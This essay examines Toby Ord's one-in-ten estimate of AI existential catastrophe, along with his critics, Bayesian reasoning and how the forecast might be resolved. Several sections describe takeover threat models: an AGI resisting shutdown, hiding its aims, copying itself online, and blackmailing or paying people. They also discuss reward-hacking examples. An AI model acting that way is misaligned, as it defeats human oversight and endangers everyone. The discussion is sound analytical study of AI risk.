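# Scoring Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential catastrophe from AI

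## The estimate and the terms needed to judge it

In *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, published in March 2020, the Australian philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned artificial intelligence in the next hundred years at one in ten. An AI system is unaligned if it acts on goals that differ from what people want. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a world in which people live on but have permanently lost control over their future. A plague that killed most of the people alive would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

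Ord was then a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that closed in 2024. His earlier work dealt with global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members had pledged more than a billion dollars to charity by 2020, and helped to start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. He gave his fullest account of his numbers at the time in an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Ord was a trustee of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and the interview is friendly, but the hosts did ask him how far he would stand by the figures.

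The book's argument starts from how long humans have survived, which is roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion (own arithmetic), so the natural risk must be far lower. There is no such track record for dangers that people have only just invented. Ord calls the period since the first atomic test in 1945 the Precipice, a time when humanity has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned the restraint that power requires. He thinks this period can last a few centuries at most, because people will either reduce the risk or eventually suffer an existential catastrophe.

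### Table 6.1

Ord's figures for each danger stand together in the book's Table 6.1. Its rows, with "anthropogenic" meaning caused by people, are these:

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
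| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimates are chances of existential catastrophe, a wider category than human extinction. People often describe them as chances of extinction, as Wiblin does while reading the table aloud to Ord. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because the outcome Ord has most in mind is a loss of control that some or all of humanity might survive.

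AI accounts for more than half of the total risk in Ord's table, and he rates it a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. His total of one in six, or 16.7%, is rough. Adding the rows gives 19%, and treating them as independent risks gives just under 18% (own arithmetic). These differences are meaningless because the estimates are rounded so heavily.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) reproduces Ord's table of estimates and quotes the caption's warning that readers should take the figures as showing the right order of magnitude, and that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. A reader who replied to Aird pointed out that the two parts of the warning mean nearly the same thing, because a number rounded to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale can be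 off by at most a factor of the square root of ten, which is about 3.2.

Michael Aird, who was working with the research group Convergence Analysis, thought that even this was surprisingly confident. He suggested that a person might study a subject like existential risk for ten years and still not know the right order of magnitude. For AI, the uncertainty is also lopsided, because the right figure could well be a hundred times smaller than 10% but can't be more than ten times as large.

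Ord told Wiblin and Koehler that he had tried to keep his subjective estimates in this one table, separate from the scientific figures in the rest of the book, and that he did not expect the few pages on each risk to compel readers to accept his conclusion. He gave numbers because he thought it "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book on the subject and only call the risks "serious" or "severe", words that could describe a one-in-a-million danger as well as a one-in-ten one. His estimates are forecasts that already account for humanity's efforts to protect itself. If people went on mostly ignoring the dangers, his estimate of the total risk would be about one in three instead of one in six.

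Ord bases his one-in-ten estimate for AI on two other guesses. He gives about a 50% chance that people build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within the century, and about a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if they do. In his book, AGI means AI that surpasses people in almost every domain.

### Numbers before 2020

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) had already brought the dangers of advanced AI to general readers, but none of them seems to have given an overall probability of catastrophe. The best evidence is a spreadsheet, introduced in the post *Database of existential risk estimates*, in which Aird (2020) tried to collect every published estimate of existential risk. Its lists for AI and for total risk include remarks from podcasts and figures from blog posts, but nothing from these three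 books.

Estimates existed, but mostly in places where few people would see them, and they rarely measured the same thing. The philosopher John Leslie, in *The End of the World* (1996), put humanity's chance of avoiding extinction over the next five centuries at perhaps as high as 70%. Aird, who took the figure from a secondary source, converts the remaining 30% to about 7% per century. Bostrom wrote in a 2002 paper that the chance of an existential disaster was probably at least 25%, but gave no time frame.

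The most famous figure of all is the astronomer Martin Rees's fifty-fifty, from *Our Final Century* (2003), and it is not an estimate of extinction. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review of the book, quotes the sentence. Rees gave no better than even odds that "our present civilisation" would last to the end of the century. A civilisation can fall and another can follow it, so Rees's 50% and Ord's one in six do not even disagree. (The publisher did not help by choosing the subtitle *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*.)

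The closest thing to a forerunner of Table 6.1 came from Ord's own institute. In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk filled in an informal questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median estimates for events before 2100. The median was 19% for extinction from all causes and 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI. The median for AI killing at least a billion people was also 5%. For nuclear war, the median was 10% for at least a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. The typical participant apparently thought that many people would survive a nuclear war, but that an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. One reason was that they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

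A few later estimates cover AI alone. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in a 2017 paper and found a median estimate of 5% for an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that studies global threats, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave a range of 0 to 10% for the next hundred years. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in 2019 that failure to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. He then said that he had made the number up and would give a different one if asked again.

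Aird warns against taking these estimates as support for Ord's one in ten, because many of the estimators knew one another and had seen one another's figures, and Ord worked alongside the people who ran the 2008 survey. None of them had a method that the others lacked. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They found models and historical data, of varying quality, for asteroids, volcanoes and pandemics, but every source they found on AI relied at least partly on opinion. Ord added a single author's figures for the whole range of dangers, side by side, in a book that people outside the field would read.

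### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

Ord's one-in-ten estimate is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a 10% credence in a claim would regard a £1 bet on it as fair if winning brought a £9 gain.

Odds give the same information in another form. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial, so 10% becomes 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 1 to 9. To go back the other way, odds of *a* to *b* are a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The reason for bothering with odds is that they make it very easy to calculate how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The rule for this is Bayes' rule, and in its odds form it reads:

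new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A woman wonders whether her neighbour has gone away for the week. He seldom travels, so she starts with a credence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Then she sees post sticking out of his letterbox. She puts the chance of this at 60% if he is away and 10% if he is at home, since he might not have bothered to collect it. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, so her new odds are 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. That evening a light is on in his kitchen. The chance of that is 20% if he is away, since he might own a timer, and 80% if he is at home. The likelihood ratio is 20/80, or a quarter, so her odds fall to 6 to 36, a probability of about 14%. Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that the post and the light are unrelated except through whether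 he is away. His car is also in the drive, but he always takes the train, so it would be there in either case. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and it should not change her odds.

The same calculation shows how far apart two people are when they disagree about AI. Ord remarks in the book that a sceptic who put the risk at one in 100 would not be so very far from him in terms of information. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 99 and Ord's are 1 to 9, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 would bring the sceptic to Ord's estimate (own arithmetic). Two clues as strong as the post in the letterbox would be more than enough. Someone who put the risk from AI at one in 1,000, as Ord does for nuclear war, would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111.

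The hard part is knowing the likelihood ratio. The woman could in principle estimate it by watching a hundred houses for a year and counting how often post piles up when people are in, but nobody can watch a hundred civilisations build AGI. Two people who accept Bayes' rule can therefore disagree about the likelihood ratio for the same event in AI, as well as about the starting point. Beard and colleagues point out that the starting point usually matters little, because evidence accumulates and outweighs it. With existential risk the evidence is thin, so the answer still depends heavily on the starting point.

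### A credence is not a frequency

Some probabilities come from counting. Astronomers estimate that the Earth has about a one in 1.5 million chance of being struck by an asteroid more than ten kilometres across in an average century. They believe they have found all the asteroids of that size in orbits near the Earth, and none is on course to hit in the next hundred years. Ord told his interviewers that the risk for this century is therefore at most a hundredth of the average. These figures are measurements, or close to it, but the asteroid row in Table 6.1 also depends on whether people could survive such an impact, for example by stockpiling food, and there is no count for that.

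The probability in the AI row cannot be based on an observed frequency, because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, and until it does the frequency is zero, whatever the danger. Ord accepts this in the book and defines probability as the credence that humanity *should* have, in light of the best evidence available. The "should" makes one in ten a claim about where the evidence pointed in 2020, rather than a report of Ord's state of mind, which would be correct as long as he was sincere. Other people can therefore think that he read the evidence badly.

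Ord's estimate is hard to check. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts anyone can count how many of the days were wet. Ord made one forecast about one century, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to check it. The question is whether anyone can judge how good his estimate was, and if so, when.

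## How Ord reached one in ten, and where critics dispute the steps

Ord reached one in ten by multiplying his 50% chance of AGI this century by his 20% chance of catastrophe if it comes. He put the second guess to Wiblin and colleagues the other way round, as an 80% chance that humanity comes through still in charge of its future. As a formula:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe if AGI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

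The next table shows how the product changes with each guess (own arithmetic). The columns give the conditional risk, the chance of existential catastrophe if people build AGI.

| Chance of AGI this century | Conditional risk 1% | 4% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25% | 1% | 5% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2% | **10%** | 25% | 45% |
| 75% | 0.75% | 3% | 15% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
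| 100% | 1% | 4% | 20% | 50% | 90% |

Even if AGI were certain, Ord's 10% would only double. His estimate of the risk if AGI is developed could change by a much larger factor, and nearly all of his critics' objections are about that estimate.

### Fifty per cent for AGI

Ord gets the first guess mainly from AI researchers. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 300 machine learning specialists when AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average answer was a 50% chance by 2061 and a 10% chance by 2025. The same survey produced the 5% median for an extremely bad outcome.

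Researchers who gave a 50% chance by 2061 would presumably give a higher chance by 2120, so these answers don't quite match Ord's 50% for the century. But Ord mentions in a footnote that Grace's team asked some of the researchers about all occupations instead of all tasks. Those researchers gave a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2138, so their chance by 2120 is below 50%. Ord's 50% falls between the answers to two nearly identical questions, and the dates those answers give for a 50% chance are 77 years apart.

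Ord treats the survey only as a measure of what experts find plausible. In the interview he added that surveys of the public also come out at about 50%, and that the figure fits what he knows of the field, as someone whose first degree was in computer science. He thought anyone with a wildly different number would have to explain why.

James Fodor, a member of the effective altruism movement but not of its circle of AI safety researchers, reviewed Ord's book at length in 2020. He doubted that AI researchers know much about when AGI will come, because they study statistical techniques and have no special knowledge of technological history or the limits of human ability. Their predecessors had made wildly optimistic forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s and again in the 1980s. Fodor also thought Ord had made too much of an AI system that taught itself dozens of Atari video games, because in an Atari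 game, unlike in the real world, the player has few possible actions, can see everything and gets a score.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied to Fodor that he would still ask AI experts first, because specialists in forecasting trends would not know which trends to follow. He thought that not knowing when AGI will arrive was no reason to call the risk low. He also pointed out that AI systems already played complex strategy games that had vast numbers of possible moves and much hidden information. The remaining limitation was the need for a clear score. Shah bet that AI would overcome it within five years, and in March 2023 he added that ChatGPT had settled the matter.

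Fodor's technical doubts look much weaker now than when he raised them, but they didn't affect his estimate, because he too gave AGI a 50% chance. His final figure for the risk was still 200 times lower than Ord's, and the whole gap comes from the second guess, the probability of existential catastrophe if AGI is developed.

### Twenty per cent for losing control

Ord argues in the book that humans, rather than chimpanzees, control the future of life on Earth because of human mental abilities. People who built AGI would give up that advantage, so without a very good plan they should expect to lose control too. The plan would have to make AGI either obey people or have the same goals as them.

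Ord thinks the methods of 2020 could do neither. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for some results and not for others, and the system gets better at obtaining reward. Human values are too complex to write down as a rule for giving reward, and nobody can yet infer them fully from how people behave. An AGI trained this way would therefore have a flawed copy of human values. It would also have reasons to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, and to gather money and computing power, because these would help it get more reward. Since people would object, it would have a reason to hide its aims until they could no longer resist. It would not need robots, because it could copy itself across the internet, steal money, and pay or blackmail people to act for it, as human criminals already do.

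The argument could support 5% or 60% as easily as 20%. In support of 20%, Ord told his interviewers that people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to share human goals, find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. This is weak evidence, because people tend to go into alignment research when they already believe the problem is hard. Machine-learning researchers were less pessimistic. When Grace's team asked them to assume that AI at this level would exist, their median estimate was 5%, a quarter of Ord's figure. Ord quotes the 5% in his book as a remarkably high estimate for a field to make about its own goal. But he used these experts only for his first guess, the 50% chance that such AI arrives, and not for the 20%. With their 5%, he would have arrived at 2.5% instead of 10% (own arithmetic).

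Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, thought 20% was a strong claim for another reason. Almost nobody wants this outcome, and it can happen only through people's own actions. Ord partly agreed, because the more obvious the danger is, the less likely people are to build it. But governments built nuclear weapons knowing what they could do, and even saw the prospect of mutual destruction as an advantage. He was more worried that the arguments about AI would never be quite conclusive, so some developers would put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and the second group would go ahead.

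### Averaging and the sceptical prior

Ord does not think he knows the true conditional risk. He told Wiblin and Koehler that he spreads his belief about the danger from AI over a broad range of possible chances and takes the average. Such an average can be much higher than most of the possibilities. Suppose someone thinks the conditional risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 69%. The average is 20%, although three of the four figures are lower (own arithmetic). Learning the true figure would probably lower this person's estimate, but until then 20% is the right credence.

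The estimate depends heavily on which figures go into the range. Koehler asked whether someone with little evidence should start from a sceptical prior, meaning a low probability, and raise it only as far as the evidence requires. Ord thought this was a custom of scientific debate, where anyone who makes a startling claim has to prove it. The custom may protect a community from false alarms, but in his view it doesn't tell anyone what to believe. He thought people should take "a realistic stance on everything". He said the chance of humans losing control once AI surpasses them could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 95%, and he saw no reason to start near zero. With a 50% chance of AGI, that gives an overall risk of between 2.5% and 47.5% (own arithmetic).

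The philosopher Will MacAskill, who helped Ord start effective altruism, had a more exact reason for starting low. Humanity might last a million centuries, so before considering any evidence, he gave this century about a one-in-a-million chance of being the most important. He put the existential risk this century, from all causes, at under 1%. Ord objected that MacAskill's starting point would make extinction this century almost impossible before anyone had examined a single danger. He argued that early centuries should get more of the probability, because an early extinction rules out any later one. He would start with a constant but unknown chance and count human lives instead of centuries. About 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance that this is the most important time would be roughly one in 20.

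Ord told Wiblin that a sceptic's estimate of 2% is "just not all that different" from his own, and that people should do much the same things in either case. He says the same in the book about a sceptic at one in 100. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.4 would move a sceptic from 2% to 10% (own arithmetic), but equally modest evidence in the other direction would bring Ord down to 2%. The calculation shows how loosely the evidence determines the estimate, and it gives no reason to prefer the higher figure.

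### Power, motive and permanence

Fodor broke Ord's second guess into three steps. An AGI would have to gain the power to take over, have a reason to do so, and then either kill everyone or keep control for good. He gave each step a 10% chance, for a conditional risk of one in 1,000 and an overall risk of one in 2,000. To reach Ord's estimate, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 222 (own arithmetic). Fodor warned readers not to take his figures very seriously and said he gave them mainly to show where he disagreed.

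Fodor thought Ord overstated how much power comes from intelligence. He argued that people are no cleverer than they were 10,000 years ago, and owe their greater power to cooperation and accumulated knowledge. Ord had cited Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who gained control of a large part of the world. Fodor replied that none of them was among the great minds of his time, and that they mostly took over existing armies and governments. He thought an AI without a body would struggle to inspire the loyalty and fear these men relied on. Shah saw no reason why it couldn't do this through a laptop screen, as people were doing in 2020. He added that if power comes from some other ability, future AI could surpass people at that too.

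Fodor doubted that the outcome would be permanent because an AI's goals might change over time, as people's do. This is probably the weakest of his steps. Shah gave less than a 1% chance that an AI misaligned enough to subjugate humanity would later change its mind and stop. Replacing Fodor's 10% for permanence with 99% makes his overall estimate ten times as high, about one in 200 (own arithmetic).

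Shah then put his own numbers on Fodor's steps, in two versions:

| Step | Fodor | Shah, one dominant AI | Shah, many AIs acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build AGI this century | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| It is able to take over | 10% | 5% | 95% |
| It has a reason to | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| The result is permanent | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Overall risk | 0.05% | about 1% | about 8% |

Shah expected a world of many AI systems, none of which could easily overpower everyone else, so he thought the last column described the real danger better. His result in that column is close to Ord's. Within the same reply, his figures differed by a factor of almost seven depending on how he described the route to catastrophe.

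Motive is the hardest step to judge. Ord's reasoning is a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Fodor objected that this assumes an AI will maximize its reward, whereas people often settle for good enough. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) goes further, arguing that even if power would help an AI reach its goals, it may not seek power, and if it does, it may stop far short of permanently disempowering humanity. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

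Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Researchers have also seen training go wrong in odd ways, though mostly in very simple systems. One agent rewarded for opening chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. In a well-known example, Stuart Russell imagines an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. He also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which most formal arguments for power-seeking build, and concludes that it doesn't prove the strong claim either.

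The exchange with GPT-4o is less reassuring than it looks, because an AI that planned to deceive people would give the same answer as a harmless one. Ord had already written in 2020 that an AGI would understand that people did not share its goals and would therefore deceive them. Thorstad acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it. His stronger point is that nobody has shown why an AI would care so little about people. Ord can reply that he needs only a one-in-five chance of failure, not proof, but then the two are again disagreeing about how much credence to give an unproven claim.

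Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Ord's at the Future of Humanity Institute, also questioned the argument. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed him four months after Ord's interview, in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He mainly criticised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but Ord's chapter concentrates on the same sort of scenario, as Aird points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. In the classic version, a single AI quickly goes from unremarkable to overwhelmingly capable while the rest of the world stays much as it is now. Garfinkel thought gradual progress was more likely, in which case people would encounter milder forms of the problem first and could learn from them.

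Soon afterwards, he answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. His doubts had lowered his estimate by about a factor of ten. He still thought the risk justified a lot of work, and 80,000 Hours reported that he ranked AI among the very best things to work on. One reader replied that the classic arguments were overextended rather than wrong, and that newer ones had added the missing premises. Gradual progress also does not rule out every scenario in Ord's book. In one, people gradually hand over more and more power to AI systems that do not share their values.

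### High estimates where the evidence is thinnest

Ord gives his highest estimate to the danger he calls the most speculative in the book. In the interview, Koehler noticed that he rated dangers higher the less precedent they had, and asked whether the lack of precedent was part of the reason. Ord said there was a strong connection. Precedents provide data, and the data usually show that catastrophes are rare. For something entirely new, no data rule out the worst possibilities, so they stay in the average.

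Koehler objected that people would then have to worry most about dangers nobody has thought of. Ord agreed that ignorance alone is not enough and that there must also be a positive reason for concern. He had two such reasons for AI. One was the comparison with humanity's own rise to power through intelligence, and the other was the argument that a system built to maximise something would have reasons to deceive people and take control. Without these he would be "a lot less concerned". He would also worry less if AI only answered questions and nobody could or would turn it into an agent. Thorstad disputes one of Ord's two reasons in a 2026 paper, so the paper bears directly on Ord's estimate.

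Garfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, has explained how the pattern could arise even if AI is not very dangerous. When people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, a credence of around 10% is often reasonable. If they could then study the threat properly, they would have about a 90% chance of ending up less worried. They can do this for climate change, which has tested models and a historical record. For AI they have mostly loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of present systems, which may not resemble future ones, so they stay about as worried as they were at first. Garfinkel doesn't think this makes them irrational. Someone can expect that better evidence would lower their estimate and still worry more about AI than about climate change, because there is a small chance that the evidence would show the risk to be much higher.

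He adds that when evidence is this weak, estimates depend heavily on the probability people start from. Some ask, "How would the world look different if AI wasn't going to kill everyone?", which makes sense only if they start from a high probability. Garfinkel starts from a low one and would need arguments to raise it.

Thorstad is less forgiving of this pattern, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable". As each danger that scientists can study turns out to be small, he says, effective altruists move their concern to the ones that nobody can study. In February 2025, in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert put to him the obvious defence that if the measurable risks are low, any serious risk must come from the others. Thorstad agreed, but said that nothing shows any serious risk remains. Someone who has checked 49 of 50 sentences and found them true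 can be confident that the last is false only if they already know that one of the 50 is false. Otherwise, they should expect the last to be true as well. Thorstad would put the total risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's one in six.

The comparison is only partly fair to Ord. Asteroids and volcanoes are low on his list because humans have survived them for so long, but that record is almost no evidence about machines more capable than people. A history of false alarms is a reason to distrust those who raise them, but not evidence about the machines. Thorstad's case for a low figure is also about extinction (he argues that species are hard to wipe out), whereas Ord told his interviewers, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk".

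But another of Thorstad's remarks does apply to Ord's method. He said that when experts' forecasts of a tiny risk vary widely, averaging them will always push the result up, because the highest forecasts dominate the average. The same happens when one person averages several possible figures. In the earlier example of four equally likely figures, cutting the weight on 69% from one in four to one in 20, and splitting the rest equally among the other three, lowers the average from 20% to 7% (own arithmetic). An estimate like Ord's therefore depends mostly on how much weight he gives the worst cases, for which he has the least evidence.

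### The case for more than 20%

Other critics think Ord is too optimistic. They find an 80% chance of success hard to explain if nobody knows how to align an AGI and the people trying to find out are not hopeful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued this for many years. He wrote in *Time* magazine that if someone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The article is quoted in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post that is sceptical of such forecasts.

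The most detailed version of this dispute concerns a different estimate, made in 2021 by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He divided the route to an AI catastrophe into six steps, from the building of powerful AI agents to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5% by 2070. A year later he raised this to more than 10%, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the original 5% "much too low" and estimated about 77% by 2070. He gave the technology an 85% chance of arriving by then, so he put the risk if it arrived at about 90%, compared with Ord's 20%.

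Soares also objected to how Carlsmith set up the calculation. Multiplying a long series of steps towards catastrophe tends to give a small number, even when each step is likely. Six steps at 60% each come to about 5%. But survival may also need many things to go right. If it needs six, each with a 90% chance, the chance of all six is only 53%, which leaves a 47% risk (own arithmetic). The forecaster Eli Lifland similarly complained that Carlsmith had asked how the world might reach catastrophe when he could have asked how it might reach lasting safety. The objection applies even more strongly to Fodor, who multiplied three steps of 10% each. It mostly doesn't apply to Ord, whose calculation has only two factors.

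The distance between Ord and MIRI puzzled some readers. In *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether the rest of Ord's institute was equally optimistic. One person replied that in a survey of people who work on long-term AI risk, the average was closer to Ord's figure than to MIRI's. Another thought that Yudkowsky's near-certainty needed more explaining than Ord's 10%. In terms of evidence, the second reply is correct, because going from 10% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 9, and going from 50% to 99% takes a further ratio of 99 (own arithmetic).

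Ord had given part of his answer in 2020, since his estimate already allows for people's efforts to reduce the danger. He also thought uncertainty limits pessimism as well as optimism, because someone who admits they don't know what AGI will look like can't be 90% sure it will end in catastrophe.

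## What would count as the estimate coming true

Ord and his critics may not have the same event in mind when they argue about the size of his estimate. Forecasters use the term "resolution" for settling whether a forecast came true, by a stated test and date. Someone forecasting rain, for example, can specify in advance a gauge, an amount of rain and an hour for reading the gauge. Ord gave a date and a rough description of the event, but no test for whether it had happened. That is hardly a fault in a book for general readers, but anyone who wants to check the estimate has to fill in the missing details, and people will do so differently.

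### Lost potential, with or without deaths

Ord's one-in-ten figure covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but cannot escape a bad situation. His estimate for extinction alone must therefore be lower, as someone pointed out in reply to *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, but the book's table does not show how much lower. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he didn't call AI an extinction risk because even an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone. Humans could be the most interesting thing within its reach, and it might keep them, with no say in what came next, as a source of evidence about how to pursue its own goals.

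On Ord's definition, the catastrophe happens when humanity loses its potential, which may be long before anyone dies. In his example of an asteroid strike, the catastrophe comes before the impact, at the last moment when people could still have launched a mission to deflect the asteroid or begun to store enough food. He did not name the equivalent moment for AI. It could be the day an AI system hides copies of itself across the internet, because he writes that it would then be practically impossible to destroy, or an earlier day when the last government able to stop the project decided not to. A judge might therefore have to date the catastrophe to a year in which nothing seemed to happen.

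Some existential catastrophes might never be recognised as catastrophes. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, another of Aird's posts, collects what Ord's book says about this. If humanity could achieve far more than it has so far, anything that permanently kept civilisation at its present level would count, such as an irrevocable decision to give up new technology. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate a child, where nobody suffers at the time. He also allows for a "desired dystopia", a future that people choose and approve of. In one of his examples, humanity deliberately replaces itself with machines without realising that they cannot feel anything, so an opinion poll taken just before the change would not reveal the problem.

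### How much loss, and how permanent

Ord writes that he leaves the thresholds vague. For a catastrophe to count, the greater part of humanity's potential must be gone and very little must remain, though there may still be a remote chance of recovery.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves has tried to make this exact. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, first considers taking "potential" to mean the best future that is still possible. She then imagines a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before, because the dictatorship might still fall, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential at all. That seems wrong. Greaves concludes that potential should mean expected value, which is the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event is then an existential catastrophe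 if:

expected value before − expected value after > α × (expected value before − expected value if humanity died out at once)

α is the fraction of the future's expected value that must be lost for an event to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and the choice can change whether an event counts. Suppose the future is worth 100 before an AI takeover and would be worth 0 if humanity died out. After the takeover, there is a 5% chance that people regain control and the full 100, and a 95% chance of permanent AI rule worth 10. The expected value is now 14.5, a loss of 85.5%, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90% (own arithmetic). Historians who agreed on α could still disagree about the chance of regaining control or the value of a future under AI rule.

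If a catastrophe requires an actual loss of most of the future's value, people living just after a takeover cannot be certain that it was a catastrophe, because the new regime may yet fall. If a loss of expected value is enough, they need only show that the regime will very probably last, but their evidence may mislead them. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", AI has made a dictatorship permanent and only its inner circle knows. Everyone else, possibly including whoever is judging Ord's estimate, reasonably hopes for a successful revolt. Greaves thinks the catastrophe is the takeover itself, and that people who later discovered the truth would be learning about a catastrophe that had already happened.

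Researchers who tried to turn Ord's definition into a forecasting question found it too hard. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a 2024 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. Josh Rosenberg explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the team had wanted to stay closer to Ord's wording, but could not find satisfactory tests for an unrecoverable dystopia or, especially, for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They asked instead about extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. They defined a collapse as a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, beginning before 2100 and lasting at least a million years.

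That definition is precise, although nobody could confirm a collapse for a million years. It also leaves out the outcome Ord has most in mind. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeovers. In most of them, he thought, the economy would grow enormously and the AI systems would keep some people alive. He proposed asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people, and whether either nobody had intended them to rule or the people who appointed them would come to regret it. A judge could apply this test within a human lifetime, but would have to decide what people would have thought with better information.

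### Which AI disasters belong in the row

Even if everyone agreed that a catastrophe had happened, they would still have to decide whether unaligned AI had caused it. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird listed five ways in which AI could bring about an existential catastrophe:

- An AI system is not even trying to do what its operators want, and seizes power for its own ends.
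- It tries to do what they want but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- It does exactly what they want, but they are malicious or hungry for power.
- It follows the values people believe they have, which are not the values they would hold after more thought.
- It has no aims of its own but makes the world more dangerous as a side effect, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

Ord's chapter is mostly about an AI that seizes power. He also mentions developers who care more about winning wars or making profits than about human values, and lists a slow handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of AI as "other threats". Aird could not tell whether the one in ten covers everything on his list. If it does not, Ord may have thought the remaining dangers negligible, but that is hard to believe because his table includes a one-in-a-billion risk. Or he may have thought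 them serious and left them out, in which case the total danger from AI is higher than one in ten. Aird suspected that each of the first four items on his list could add substantially to the risk.

In the interview, Ord described his 10% as the chance that humans create something more intelligent than themselves and do not remain in charge of their future. A slow handover fits that description as well as a sudden takeover does. Misuse fits it badly, because some humans remain in charge. Ord's table has a separate row for "other anthropogenic risks", at one in 50, which includes dystopian scenarios along with nanotechnology, aliens and microbes brought back from other planets. A tyranny that relied on AI would fit better there. Ord probably meant to divide the risks this way, but a judge would have to infer it.

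### 2100 or 2120

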